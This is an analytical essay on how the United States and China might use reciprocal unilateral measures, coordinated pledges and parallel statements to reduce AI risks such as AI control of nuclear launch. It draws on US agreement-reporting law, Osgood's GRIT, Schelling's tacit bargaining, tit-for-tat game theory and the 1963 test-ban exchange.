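# Reciprocal Unilateral Measures and Parallel Declarations in US–China AI Risk Reduction

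## Forms of commitment and their political cost at home

A reciprocal unilateral measure is a step that one government takes alone and then continues, widens or reverses depending on how another government responds. Parallel statements are separate national accounts or declarations that match in subject and timing but share no document. Diplomats have used both for decades, mostly over nuclear weapons, when they could not negotiate an agreement or when one would have done too much political damage at home. Both now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the two countries share some of the dangers, including an automated system that sets off a nuclear exchange, a model that escapes its developers' control, and a terrorist group with expert help. No treaty between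 them covers any of these dangers.

Mistrust and domestic politics both make it hard for the United States and China to make commitments to each other on AI risk. An American president who signs something with Beijing has to defend it in Congress and on television. A Chinese leader who signs something with Washington must not seem to have accepted a stronger power's terms. The political damage to either leader depends a good deal on the form of the commitment.

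### One promise in four forms

Suppose both governments want to promise that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon.

The two governments could negotiate and issue a *joint text*, a single document that might read, "The United States and China will not permit any AI system to launch a nuclear weapon." Officials will have argued over "permit", "AI system" and "launch" in both English and Chinese, and agreed to any vagueness that remains. Anyone can later compare either government's conduct with the same sentence.

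With *coordinated unilateral pledges* the diplomats still talk beforehand, but each government then makes a public promise about its own conduct, in its own name. The White House announces that the United States will keep the launch of nuclear weapons in human hands. An hour later the Foreign Ministry in Beijing announces that China will never let AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The two sides have settled who speaks, when, and roughly to what effect. They have not necessarily settled the difference between launching a weapon and deciding to use one. (An AI system that merely carries out a human's order would arguably breach the American promise and not the Chinese one.)

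A *reciprocal unilateral measure* needs no prior talks. Washington might declare that from 1 January no American AI system will have the technical means to launch a nuclear weapon, that the rule will last one year, and that the president will renew it if China adopts a comparable rule. Beijing can match this, do less, or ignore it. The expiry date lets the government that moved first drop the rule without appearing to break a promise.

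*Parallel statements* typically follow a meeting, when each government publishes a readout, its own summary of the meeting. In the American readout, the two presidents agreed that AI must never launch a nuclear weapon. In the Chinese readout, the two sides exchanged views on AI and stressed human control. The readouts match in subject and date, but it is much harder to tell whether China promised anything, because only the American one contains a promise.

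These forms can be hard to tell apart. Coordinated pledges also come out as separate documents, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether anyone arranged them. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) faced this problem in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, for which they collected more than three thousand non-binding agreements that the United States had made over three decades. They counted only agreements with a joint text, which excluded the EU-US Privacy Shield, an arrangement on data flows. The US Commerce Department had issued a policy on its own after negotiating with the European Union, and the European Commission then issued its own decision finding the policy adequate. For the same reason, they left the 2015 cybersecurity understanding between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping out of their category of joint statements, since the White House announced it in a fact sheet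 and China in a readout. They nonetheless thought that an undisclosed agreement probably lay behind the two announcements.

### Binding force and shared wording

Discussions of informal diplomacy tend to conflate whether international law governs a commitment with whether the governments share a single text. A treaty, in the international sense, is a written agreement between states that international law governs, and a state that breaks one becomes liable to legal remedies such as reparations and countermeasures. Breaking a non-binding agreement carries no such consequences, however solemn its language. Whether a commitment is binding does not determine whether it is set out in one document or several.

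| | One shared text | Separate texts |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | A treaty or a binding executive agreement | A declaration by which one state means to bind itself |
| Not legally binding | The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972; the US–China climate statement of April 2021 | The 2015 announcements on cybersecurity |

A unilateral commitment can be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) recognizes that unilateral commitments are occasionally binding but does not count them as international agreements.

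In American practice, the parties' intention determines whether a text is binding, and the verbs are supposed to show that intention. The State Department advises negotiators to keep "shall", "agree" and "undertake" out of a non-binding document and to write "should" or "intend to" instead. Agencies do not always follow this advice. Bradley and colleagues found "will", which the department also discourages, in 69% of the formal non-binding agreements they collected. The parties themselves sometimes disagree about whether a text is binding. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding.

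A non-binding joint text avoids the Senate just as well as separate pledges do, so avoiding the Senate, though often given as a reason for separate pledges, is not a reason to prefer them to a joint text. If separate pledges are politically easier for a president, it must be for another reason.

### The cost in Washington

*The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith 2020) starts from the constitutional clause that lets the president make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". With every senator present, that takes 67 votes, more seats than either party has held since the 1960s. The Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999, and presidents have since sent it fewer and fewer treaties. Bradley and colleagues count about 23 submissions a year under Bill Clinton, 12 under George W. Bush and 5 under Obama; Joe Biden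 had submitted three in all by the end of 2022. John Kerry, then secretary of state, told a House committee that the Iran deal was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

A president can also bind the country through an executive agreement, which does not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate but does need a legal basis. *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists the three that the State Department recognises, which are an earlier treaty, a statute, or the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. Courts have said little about the extent of the Article II powers. They have upheld agreements that settle claims against foreign governments, but these are very different from arms control. The department has nonetheless relied on the president's role as commander-in-chief and conductor of foreign relations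 for agreements such as a security agreement with Ukraine. A president might rely on the same powers to make a binding promise about nuclear launch. Congress might object, and it has in the past forbidden presidents to join certain types of agreement without its approval.

None of this applies to non-binding instruments. The executive branch claims that it can make them on almost any subject, and until recently it did not have to tell Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required it to report international agreements other than treaties, but the State Department read "agreements" to mean only binding ones. Congress closed part of this gap in December 2022. Since September 2023, the secretary of state has had to send Congress each month the text of every "qualifying non-binding instrument" finalised in the previous month and its legal authority, and to publish most of them within a set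 period. The State Department (2023) wrote the detailed rules that October.

An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of either house's foreign policy committee has written to the secretary about it. The factors in judging significance include whether the instrument matters to relations with another country, starts a new policy, would require a change in American law, or interests Congress or the public. A serious AI commitment with China would easily meet this test. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department has reported a multilateral political understanding on the military use of AI and the memorandum of understanding that the United States and Iran signed in Islamabad in June 2026.

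The law has wide exceptions. It exempts every non-binding instrument that rests on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. In settling a lawsuit, the Defense Department told Bradley and colleagues that it had identified more than six thousand such agreements. The rules also say that texts recording the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials will mostly not go to Congress if the government publishes them within 30 days. And the law requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but not non-binding oral understandings.

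#### Do separate pledges escape the reporting duty?

Neither the statute nor the regulation mentions coordinated pledges, so the answer is an inference, and it differs with the facts.

A pledge that one government makes entirely on its own does not qualify, because a qualifying instrument must be one that the United States negotiates, concludes or carries out with a foreign government or other foreign body. A president who announces a policy and hopes that Beijing will follow has done none of those things. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a president who promises money to earthquake victims abroad, which is an important undertaking but not an agreement.

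Pledges arranged between the two governments may be treated differently, because the same passage tells officials to check whether an undertaking is "truly unilateral in nature" or belongs to a larger bilateral set. That test appears only in the criteria for binding agreements. But the criteria for non-binding instruments cover any "undertaking, document, or set of documents", including an exchange of correspondence, and state that form and structure do not determine significance. Two pledges whose content American and Chinese diplomats negotiated with each other look very much like a set of documents. A government lawyer could reply that the two sides never finalised anything together and that each remains free to reword its own promise. The first reading seems stronger where each government gave its pledge in exchange for the other's, and the lawyer's reply is stronger where there was less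 contact beforehand. No court appears to have decided the point.

In practice this matters less than it might seem, because pledges are public and Congress can already read them. The duty could reveal any private understanding behind the pledges, such as what counts as a breach or what each side will do if the other backs out. The Obama–Xi agreement of 2015 was still undisclosed when Bradley and colleagues wrote eight years later. A committee leader can now request such a text by letter. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee did so for arrangements with El Salvador to detain people removed from the United States, and the diplomatic notes appeared in the report for May.

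The duty is also light. It applies only once an instrument is final, so negotiations can stay secret, and it gives Congress information but no vote. Compliance has been patchy. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, made seven recommendations, including that the State Department report more promptly and completely. In August a federal court let most of a lawsuit over late and missing publication go forward. A president who chose separate pledges over a non-binding joint text just to avoid reporting would gain little for the extra effort.

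#### The charge of weakness

The larger drawback of a joint document is political. In August 2015, a month before Xi's state visit to Washington, the Republican presidential candidate Scott Walker called on Obama to cancel it, and another candidate, Donald Trump, said he would give Xi a McDonald's hamburger instead of a state dinner. Opponents can make this attack on any president who appears beside a Chinese leader with a shared document, regardless of what the document contains. A unilateral pledge is harder to attack this way because the president can present a limit on AI in nuclear command as American policy, which he would follow whatever China did.

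Under Trump, the pressure has shifted but not disappeared. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two men shared a brief hug when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and that one consultant there expected them to favour farm trade because it was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Euronews reported in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. After that warning, Trump will also find it awkward to sign anything that reads like a rule, even one he agrees with.

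### The cost in Beijing

Xi faces no opposition party that could vote a treaty down. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and the Communist Party leadership controls the outcome. His political risks concern status and Taiwan.

Chinese officials insist that the United States deal with China as an equal, usually under the phrase "mutual respect". In arms control, China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, and Beijing argues that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first because equal limits would preserve the inequality. China seems likely to make the same argument about AI. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, so a common ceiling on frontier AI could look to Beijing like a second restriction. Equality matters in ceremony as well. Ng notes that Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not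 done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and that he was returning Trump's reception of him in Washington two months earlier.

Unilateral forms are not always politically easier for Beijing than a joint text. A joint text gives China a form of recognition by putting the two countries' names side by side. A reciprocal measure puts China in the position of a pupil if Washington moves first, states its conditions and then judges whether China's response is good enough. Chinese leaders might well prefer to match such a step quietly, or to announce one of their own on a different day and deny any connection.

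Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, is the political issue that most often stops talks. The United States sells weapons to Taiwan, although it pledged in a 1982 communiqué to reduce those sales gradually. Beijing treats the sales as interference in its internal affairs and has repeatedly responded by withdrawing from unrelated talks. On 17 July 2024, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China had suspended discussion of a new round of talks on arms control and non-proliferation. The two governments had held the previous round in November 2023. Lin said the United States was entirely responsible because it had continued to sell arms to Taiwan, and he made respect for China's "core interests" a condition of resuming. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's lead in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued.

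The episode matters for the choice of form because a joint text needs meetings, which Beijing can withhold without weakening its military position. The longer the drafting takes, the more time there is for an arms sale to interrupt it. A unilateral step needs no meeting, and parallel statements need only one. Four months after the suspension, Biden and Xi each had their governments publish a statement on AI and nuclear weapons, although the arms-control talks had not resumed. These forms make a commitment easier to reach during a dispute, but they do less to keep it in place, since a state that suspends talks to punish arms sales can also end its half of a reciprocal measure over Taiwan.

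### What informality gains and loses

Scholars have argued for decades about why governments choose weaker forms of agreement when stronger ones are available. *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (Lipson 1991) gave the answer that most later work starts from. Treaties make a promise more credible by staking a nation's reputation on it. Governments choose informal agreements to avoid such a visible pledge, skip ratification, move quickly and quietly, and keep the freedom to change or renounce the deal later. Lipson did not think informal bargains were less important in substance, since one of them ended the Cuban missile crisis, but their promises are harder to see and easier to interpret in different ways.

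SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons that the Senate never approved, shows that a reciprocal unilateral measure can avoid a Senate vote but still be disputed at home. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. This policy kept limits in place that the Senate would probably have rejected. But Ronald Reagan's administration argued over it for another year before he endorsed it publicly, and even then, Lipson writes, he left unclear which parts of the treaty the country would observe. By 1985 he was accusing Moscow of irreversible violations and reserving a right to respond in proportion. He abandoned the policy in 1986.

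Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) classifies law as harder or softer by how strongly it obliges, how precise it is, and how much it delegates to courts or other third parties. Softer arrangements are easier to negotiate, limit sovereignty less, and suit problems that governments do not yet understand, while harder ones make promises more credible and leave less room for self-serving interpretation. Kal Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) objects to this sliding scale. It argues that an agreement is either a legally binding contract or a nonbinding pledge, and that how much it demands and how compliance is checked are separate choices. This distinction helps avoid the common mistake of assuming that a binding agreement must be demanding, when governments often weaken an agreement's content to make it binding.

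Shared wording does not guarantee clarity. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement, a joint text on how the two superpowers should treat each other. According to Lipson, it was so vague that it seemed to commit the United States to the Soviet idea of peaceful coexistence, which the US government did not accept. The political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement". Two honest national statements that differ openly may mislead less than a joint text that each side interprets differently, though they give outside observers less to hold either government to.

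Bradley and colleagues also identify a source of credibility that the unilateral forms lack. When a legislature openly debates and approves an agreement, the other side learns how broad the support for it is, which it cannot learn from an official's word alone. Vladimir Putin, for example, rejected Bush's proposal for a non-binding arms reduction and held out for a legally binding one, partly to make sure that the United States was committed.

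The same problem is most acute when the government changes. In 1919 Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, described his understanding with Japan over China as policy that lasted only "as long as the President and the State Department want to continue" it. Later administrations may still keep such arrangements. William Howard Taft called an agreement about jurisdiction in the cities at the ends of the Panama Canal revocable at will, but his successors kept to it. Other arrangements end abruptly, as American participation in the Iran deal did in 2018. Treaties can end too, but the United States had to give six months' notice before it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia in 2019. Beijing faces more of this risk than Washington does, because an American pledge may lapse with the next election, while Xi has no fixed date on which he must leave office.

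A non-binding promise gives enough assurance when the two governments already want the same thing, because neither gains by cheating. A promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons may be of this kind. But a government that breaks a promise to hold back the training of a powerful model might gain a lead, so the other side has good reason to ask for more than a non-binding declaration.

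## Osgood's GRIT and tit-for-tat: how reciprocal restraint works

A reciprocal unilateral measure gives a rival a reason for restraint that a bare declaration does not, because the first state will end its own restraint if the rival never reciprocates. The strength of that reason depends a good deal on what the rival could gain before the first state noticed and reacted. Two Americans developed versions of the idea around 1960, when formal disarmament talks with the Soviet Union were producing little. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, wanted to change how the two governments saw each other. Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, expected them to remain distrustful and looked for restraint that could last despite that distrust.

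### Osgood's rules

Each superpower reliably answered the other's new missiles without any signed agreement, and Osgood thought that peaceful steps might draw answers in the same way. In a talk covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he defined a unilateral initiative as any military, cultural or economic activity that was peaceful in itself and that the other side could copy. For example, the United States might withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early warning system work in both directions to show that it did not plan to strike first.

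His book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* followed in 1962. He called the strategy GRIT, for Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction. Osgood (1983) later set it out as ten rules in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*.

Four of the rules protect the state that moves first. It must keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after a nuclear attack and enough conventional forces to meet a conventional one. It takes larger steps only if the other side has reciprocated earlier ones, and otherwise keeps the risk of each step about the same. It also spreads its steps across different fields and regions, to avoid weakening itself much in any one place or seeming to corner the opponent.

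The other six concern the opponent's reaction. The state announces each step publicly in advance, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of lowering tension, and invites a response. It carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything, and continues for a considerable time even if no response comes. It chooses steps that the other side can interpret and check easily, and it does not mix them with threats, because Osgood believed that threats and conciliation destroy each other's credibility. Washington and Beijing would find that last condition hard to meet, since they often impose controls on each other in one field while they talk in another.

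A government following these rules might announce in March that it will close a forward bomber base in June. In June it closes the base and lets foreign reporters watch, although the other side has done nothing yet. If the other side then pulls back some troops, the government can take a larger step next. If not, it takes another step of about the same size somewhere else.

GRIT's invitation to reciprocate is deliberately vague. Osgood thought that a government that specified what it wanted in return would seem to be making a demand backed by a threat of retaliation. He believed that an opponent's voluntary reciprocation did more to soften its attitude than anything the first state did. The vagueness would suit a Chinese leadership that does not want to appear to be submitting its actions for Washington's approval, but it also makes it harder to decide whether a response is good enough.

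Osgood admitted that military men objected most to the rule about continuing without a response from the other side. He went further in the 1962 version. As quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), he wrote that the initiating state should continue even if events elsewhere raised tensions, and should keep the opponent from predicting the field and timing of a step before announcing it. He compared the process to courtship rather than marriage, with each side watching the other and sometimes leading, sometimes following.

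### Schelling and tacit bargaining

Schelling was less patient with an opponent who did not respond. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), he suggested that a state could make a proposal by starting or stopping some activity, and keep this up only as long as the other side did something comparable. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union already behaved like this in several ways, without having negotiated any limits. Their patrolling bombers seemed to stay behind lines that the other side could recognise, and neither jammed the other's military communications. Schelling saw no need for trust, and suspected that the two governments would understand each other better if they openly admitted their distrust.

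He was much stricter than Osgood about which limits could work. Each side has to infer an unwritten limit from the other's behaviour, so the limit must be simple and rest on a difference in kind, such as "no nuclear weapons at all" rather than "no nuclear weapons above a certain size". For the same reason, he expected a complete halt to nuclear tests to last longer than a selective one. If each side chose for itself which yields, altitudes and places to avoid, the two would probably not choose the same ones or agree that their different choices were equivalent. A complete halt would still favour one side somewhat, but neither could complain that the other had drawn the line to suit itself.

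In an informal arrangement, the other side must also understand the purpose of a measure. In a formal negotiation, two governments can agree on wording even if they disagree about why they want it. Schelling imagined the United States shifting its forces towards missile submarines, which can survive an attack and so do not have to fire quickly, on condition that the Soviet Union also built weapons that did not have to be fired quickly. Moscow might notice the new submarines but not the condition. He doubted that a large bureaucracy and a divided Congress could send a suspicious enemy a consistent message, though he thought it worth trying.

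Schelling also observed that a single measure usually benefits one side more than the other, whereas the biases in a larger package tend to cancel out. States that proceed one step at a time may therefore never find a step that both consider fair, which counts in favour of negotiated agreements. Osgood's advice to vary the steps helps only partly, because the side that loses on the first step has to trust that a later one will make up for it.

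Political scientists came to call this kind of process tacit bargaining. Downs and Rocke (1990) use the term for a state's attempt to use actions rather than rhetoric to bring about an outcome that requires voluntary behaviour by both sides. This excludes coercion, such as destroying a rival's computing centre to limit its AI programme.

### Tit-for-tat

Game theorists study conditional restraint with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For two states in an arms race, cooperating means holding back and defecting means pressing ahead. The table gives one state's payoff for each combination of choices.

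| | The rival cooperates | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| The state cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| The state defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The state gains by defecting whatever the rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. The rival faces the same payoffs, so if they play only once, both defect and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by cooperating.

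Repetition can change the result. A state that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The strategy's success depends on w, the weight that the rival puts on the next round compared with the present one. If w is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. Impatience lowers w, and so does any chance that the relationship will end.

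A rival that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player gets 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which comes to 3/(1 − w). One that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation pays at least as well if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A more cunning rival defects every other round. It gets 5, then 0 while it cooperates and takes its punishment, then 5 again. Over each pair of rounds it earns 5 + 0w, against 3 + 3w for steady cooperation, so cooperation pays at least as well if

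w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

Tit-for-tat therefore needs a w of at least 2/3 to deter both kinds of cheating. If w reflects only the chance of another round, the players must expect about three rounds on average.

The usual name for this condition is a long enough "shadow of the future". James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) gives the example of two states that might leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows the other could shoot down its satellites in return. Fearon also pointed out that the longer an agreement is likely to last, the more each side gains from holding out for better terms, so a long shadow can make a deal easier to enforce but harder to reach. A state that takes the first step without negotiating avoids some of that haggling.

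#### Hidden cheating and decisive leads

These thresholds assume that the victim sees a defection at once and retaliates in the next round. If retaliation takes k rounds, a permanent defector collects 5 in each of those rounds before its payoff falls to 1. Deterring defection then requires w^k ≥ 0.5, so w must be at least 0.84 for a delay of four rounds and 0.94 for a delay of twelve. If a round is a month, a state that can hide its cheating for a year will be deterred only if it is very patient.

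Besides exposing cheats, better information can help rivals limit their weapons. Schelling imagined two states that each felt safe as long as the other had no more than twice as many missiles. They could stop at a modest level if both knew the true numbers, but without that knowledge each might keep building in case the other was far ahead. But the evidence that proves how many missiles a country has may also help an enemy target them.

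A larger prize for defecting is a harder problem than a longer delay. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator yields 50 instead of 5, because it gives the defector a decisive lead. Deterring permanent defection now requires w to be at least 47/49, or about 0.96, and about 0.99 with a four-round delay. Deterring alternating defection would require w to be at least 47/3, or nearly 16, but w cannot exceed 1, so no amount of patience is enough. In the model, two patient states would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. In practice, the first loser might never get its turn, because the winner could use its lead to prevent a next round. A government that expected a secretly trained AI model to give it a lasting military advantage would face this kind of temptation, and the threat that its rival would copy its last move would not deter it.

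#### Getting out of mutual defection

If two states play tit-for-tat and both defected in the last round, they will copy each other's defections forever and score 1 point a round. Neither is aggressive, and each would cooperate if the other did. Osgood's approach of moving first can end this cycle, but it takes more than one cooperative move.

If one of them holds back in the next round anyway, it gets 0, while its rival, still copying the previous defection, gets 5. In the round after that, the rival copies the friendly move and holds back. If the initiator has gone back to copying, it defects, and the two take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2.5 each per round. If it holds back a second time instead, both cooperate from then on and get 3 each per round. This is a good argument for Osgood's unpopular rule of continuing when the rival does not reciprocate.

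Against a rival that plays tit-for-tat, the initiator loses one point in the first round and gains two in every later one, so it gains overall whenever w is above 1/3. But it cannot be sure that the rival will reciprocate. With w at 0.9, an initiator that tries twice and then gives up loses 1.9 points if the rival always defects and gains 17 if the rival plays tit-for-tat. It should therefore try if it thinks the rival has more than about a one-in-ten chance of reciprocating.

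The odds are this good only because the initiator loses so little when a step goes unanswered. If holding back alone left a state open to attack, with a payoff of −20 instead of 0, the initiator would lose even against a rival that was certain to reciprocate, because later cooperation could not make up the loss at that value of w. Osgood insisted on small steps and a secure ability to retaliate, which keep the payoff for an unanswered step close to the payoff for the existing quarrel.

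#### Mistakes

Tit-for-tat also works badly when states make mistakes. If one of two cooperating states defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, just as the first returns to cooperating. The first then retaliates for that, and they keep alternating until a second mistake either restores cooperation or starts mutual defection, which lasts until another mistake. In the long run they spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating defections, and a quarter in mutual defection. Each averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round, instead of the 3 from steady cooperation. Rarer mistakes make each of these spells longer but do not raise the average.

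It helps to forgive some defections at random. If both states forgive one defection in three, a feud ends after two retaliations on average, and the average payoff returns almost to 3 when mistakes are rare. They cannot safely forgive more than that. A rival that defected every other round would get 5 in one round and a one-in-three chance of 3 in the next, averaging 3 per round, the same as if it always cooperated. The states must forgive less if the rival is less patient. Forgiving one defection in ten deters alternating defection only if w is at least 0.74.

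*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways to slow an arms race. It takes into account imperfect intelligence, deliberate misrepresentation, and problems of interpretation and control, such as a misread satellite photograph or a commander who ignores an order. A state that may have misread an innocent act should be slow to retaliate, but if its rival may be hiding its cheating, the state has probably waited too long already. Talking to the rival may help the state tell a mistake from cheating, but pure tit-for-tat includes no talking.

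### Evidence from laboratories and diplomatic records

Osgood conceded that researchers had tested GRIT mostly in psychology laboratories. Outside the laboratory, he saw mainly isolated gestures and one sustained trial, the 1963 exchange between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold did much of the laboratory work, and his 1978 review of the experimental literature broadly supported Osgood's proposals.

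In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) compared GRIT directly with tit-for-tat. They first sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors. Each then played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. For ten rounds this opponent cooperated half the time, which gave the subjects reason to distrust it. In the next ten it followed GRIT, played tit-for-tat, or cooperated every time. Only GRIT drew cooperation, from competitors as well as cooperators.

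The other two strategies failed in ways consistent with the arithmetic. Subjects who had learned to distrust their opponent could get stuck in mutual defection with a tit-for-tat player, and they could exploit a player who always cooperated without being penalized for it. But GRIT includes announcements and invitations, so some of its advantage may have come from communication rather than from the steps themselves. The subjects also risked only points in a game and did not have to satisfy generals or voters.

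Santa Barbara (1972) reanalysed the play of real pairs in several two-person games and found that those who reached high levels of cooperation used what he called "cautious trust", a combination of cooperative signals and firmness. But in a later game, in which 120 subjects could choose among six levels of cooperation, adding tit-for-tat replies to GRIT brought no advantage over GRIT alone.

The most relevant evidence on how governments actually behave comes from *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman's study of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They used event data, which record what governments did to one another and rate each action from hostile to friendly. If governments reciprocate, a friendly turn by one should tend to precede a friendly turn by another, after allowing for how each was already behaving. Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among the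 three countries between 1948 and 1989, and found that relations improved in the later decades of that period by "two steps forward, one step back". Game theorists, psychologists and quantitative researchers had all recommended cooperative initiatives followed by reciprocal responses, and the record suggested that this advice could work between these countries.

Their statistical work also gives reasons for caution. Each government's behaviour looked like a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine, so a rival may simply continue its routine and leave a single gesture unanswered. The three relationships also affected one another unequally, so a Chinese move towards Washington in those years might have been a response to Moscow. Event data record what governments did rather than why, so they cannot show whether officials were following anything like Osgood's strategy.

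### Exploitation, tricks and costly signals

The most obvious objection to GRIT is that the rival will accept every concession and give nothing back. Osgood replied that a state following his rules keeps its ability to retaliate and makes larger concessions only when the rival reciprocates. GRIT did involve risk, he wrote, but "the risk comes in small packages", and escalating or standing still was risky too. This reply is strong for countries with large nuclear arsenals, which can retire some weapons and still destroy an attacker. It is weaker in a contest over new technology, where there is no obvious equivalent of a secure force held in reserve.

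The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz (1965), in *Unilateral Initiatives*, admired the strategy's moral ambition but thought its advocates assumed too much about both countries. They expected the American and Soviet systems to grow more alike, though peaceful coexistence might equally intensify the rivalry, and they expected officials to act reasonably under stress. He also thought they overlooked factory workers whose jobs depended on military production, and who might fear unilateral steps more than the arms race. Osgood had partly anticipated the point about stress, arguing that anxious people fall back on habit just when they need a new idea. He hoped small steps would lower the anxiety, but this assumes that leaders can take the first steps while still anxious.

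Another objection is that the rival will dismiss a concession as a trick. Osgood's psychological account explains why it may: people who see their side as good and the enemy as bad find it hard to accept evidence that does not fit. He recalled Americans in the 1960s who heard that the Soviet Union and China had become enemies and thought, "Must be a Communist trick!" His remedy was a series of steps that the other side could check, each carried out as announced. Disbelief can also lead rivals to miss opportunities, which Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, defines as situations in which at least one available alternative would have suited both sides better than no agreement. Larson asks whether the Cold War contained such chances to limit the arms race.

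However, *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) observes that states have incentives to hide or manipulate information, so a government that doubts an adversary's friendly gesture may be rational. Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance addresses this problem through costly signals, meaning acts that an insincere government would lose too much by imitating. Suppose that lasting mutual restraint is worth 10 to a sincere government, while a deceiver would gain 6 by lulling its rival and then defecting. Both would make a gesture that required giving up 1, so the rival could not tell them apart. If the gesture required giving up 8, only the sincere government would make it, because the deceiver would lose more than it gained.

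In Kydd's model, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute over how often governments can find a gesture that signals this willingness. Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other and compete, even when neither means any harm. Their opponents answer that well-meaning states should always be able to find a gesture risky enough to be believed but safe enough to try. Which side is right probably depends on how much a deceiver stands to gain. If the deceiver in the example stood to gain 50 instead of 6, it would copy any gesture that a sincere government could risk making, and the rival would learn nothing from it.

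The small steps that keep the initiator safe under GRIT often involve too little sacrifice to convince anyone. Graduation helps because later steps require more sacrifice, but a deceiver could take the early ones and stop. A state may do better to choose a step that is politically difficult at home but does little harm to its security, such as publicly overruling its own armed forces or a powerful industry. Beijing has less reason to believe a US president's promise if the president avoids every domestic fight over it.

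## US–Soviet restraint without a treaty, 1963–64 and 1991–92

The United States and the Soviet Union twice used separate announcements to restrain their nuclear arms programmes. The first exchange began in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when John F. Kennedy promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere if other countries also held back. It led to a treaty in August 1963 and to matching promises in April 1964 to make less material for bombs. In the second exchange, between September 1991 and January 1992, George H. W. Bush, Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin promised to withdraw or destroy most of their short-range nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union was breaking up.

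### From Kennedy's speech to the test ban

In his commencement speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to hold talks in Moscow on a comprehensive nuclear test ban. He also announced that, in the meantime, the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. According to the JFK Library, he asked the graduates to re-examine their attitudes towards peace and the Soviet Union.

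Kennedy's promise was a reciprocal unilateral measure, closer to Schelling's version than to Osgood's because he reserved the right to resume testing if another country did. It required little sacrifice at first, because neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962 and Kennedy was giving up only the option of a new series of tests. But Moscow could easily understand the limit, and each side could check it by collecting fallout from any explosion in the air. A government that broke the halt could have carried out only a few tests before the other resumed.

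The Soviet Union responded quickly. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the government stopped jamming the Voice of America, the US state broadcaster. In mid-June Khrushchev welcomed the speech and announced that his country would stop making strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev offered to accept a ban that left out underground tests, an idea his government had rejected the year before.

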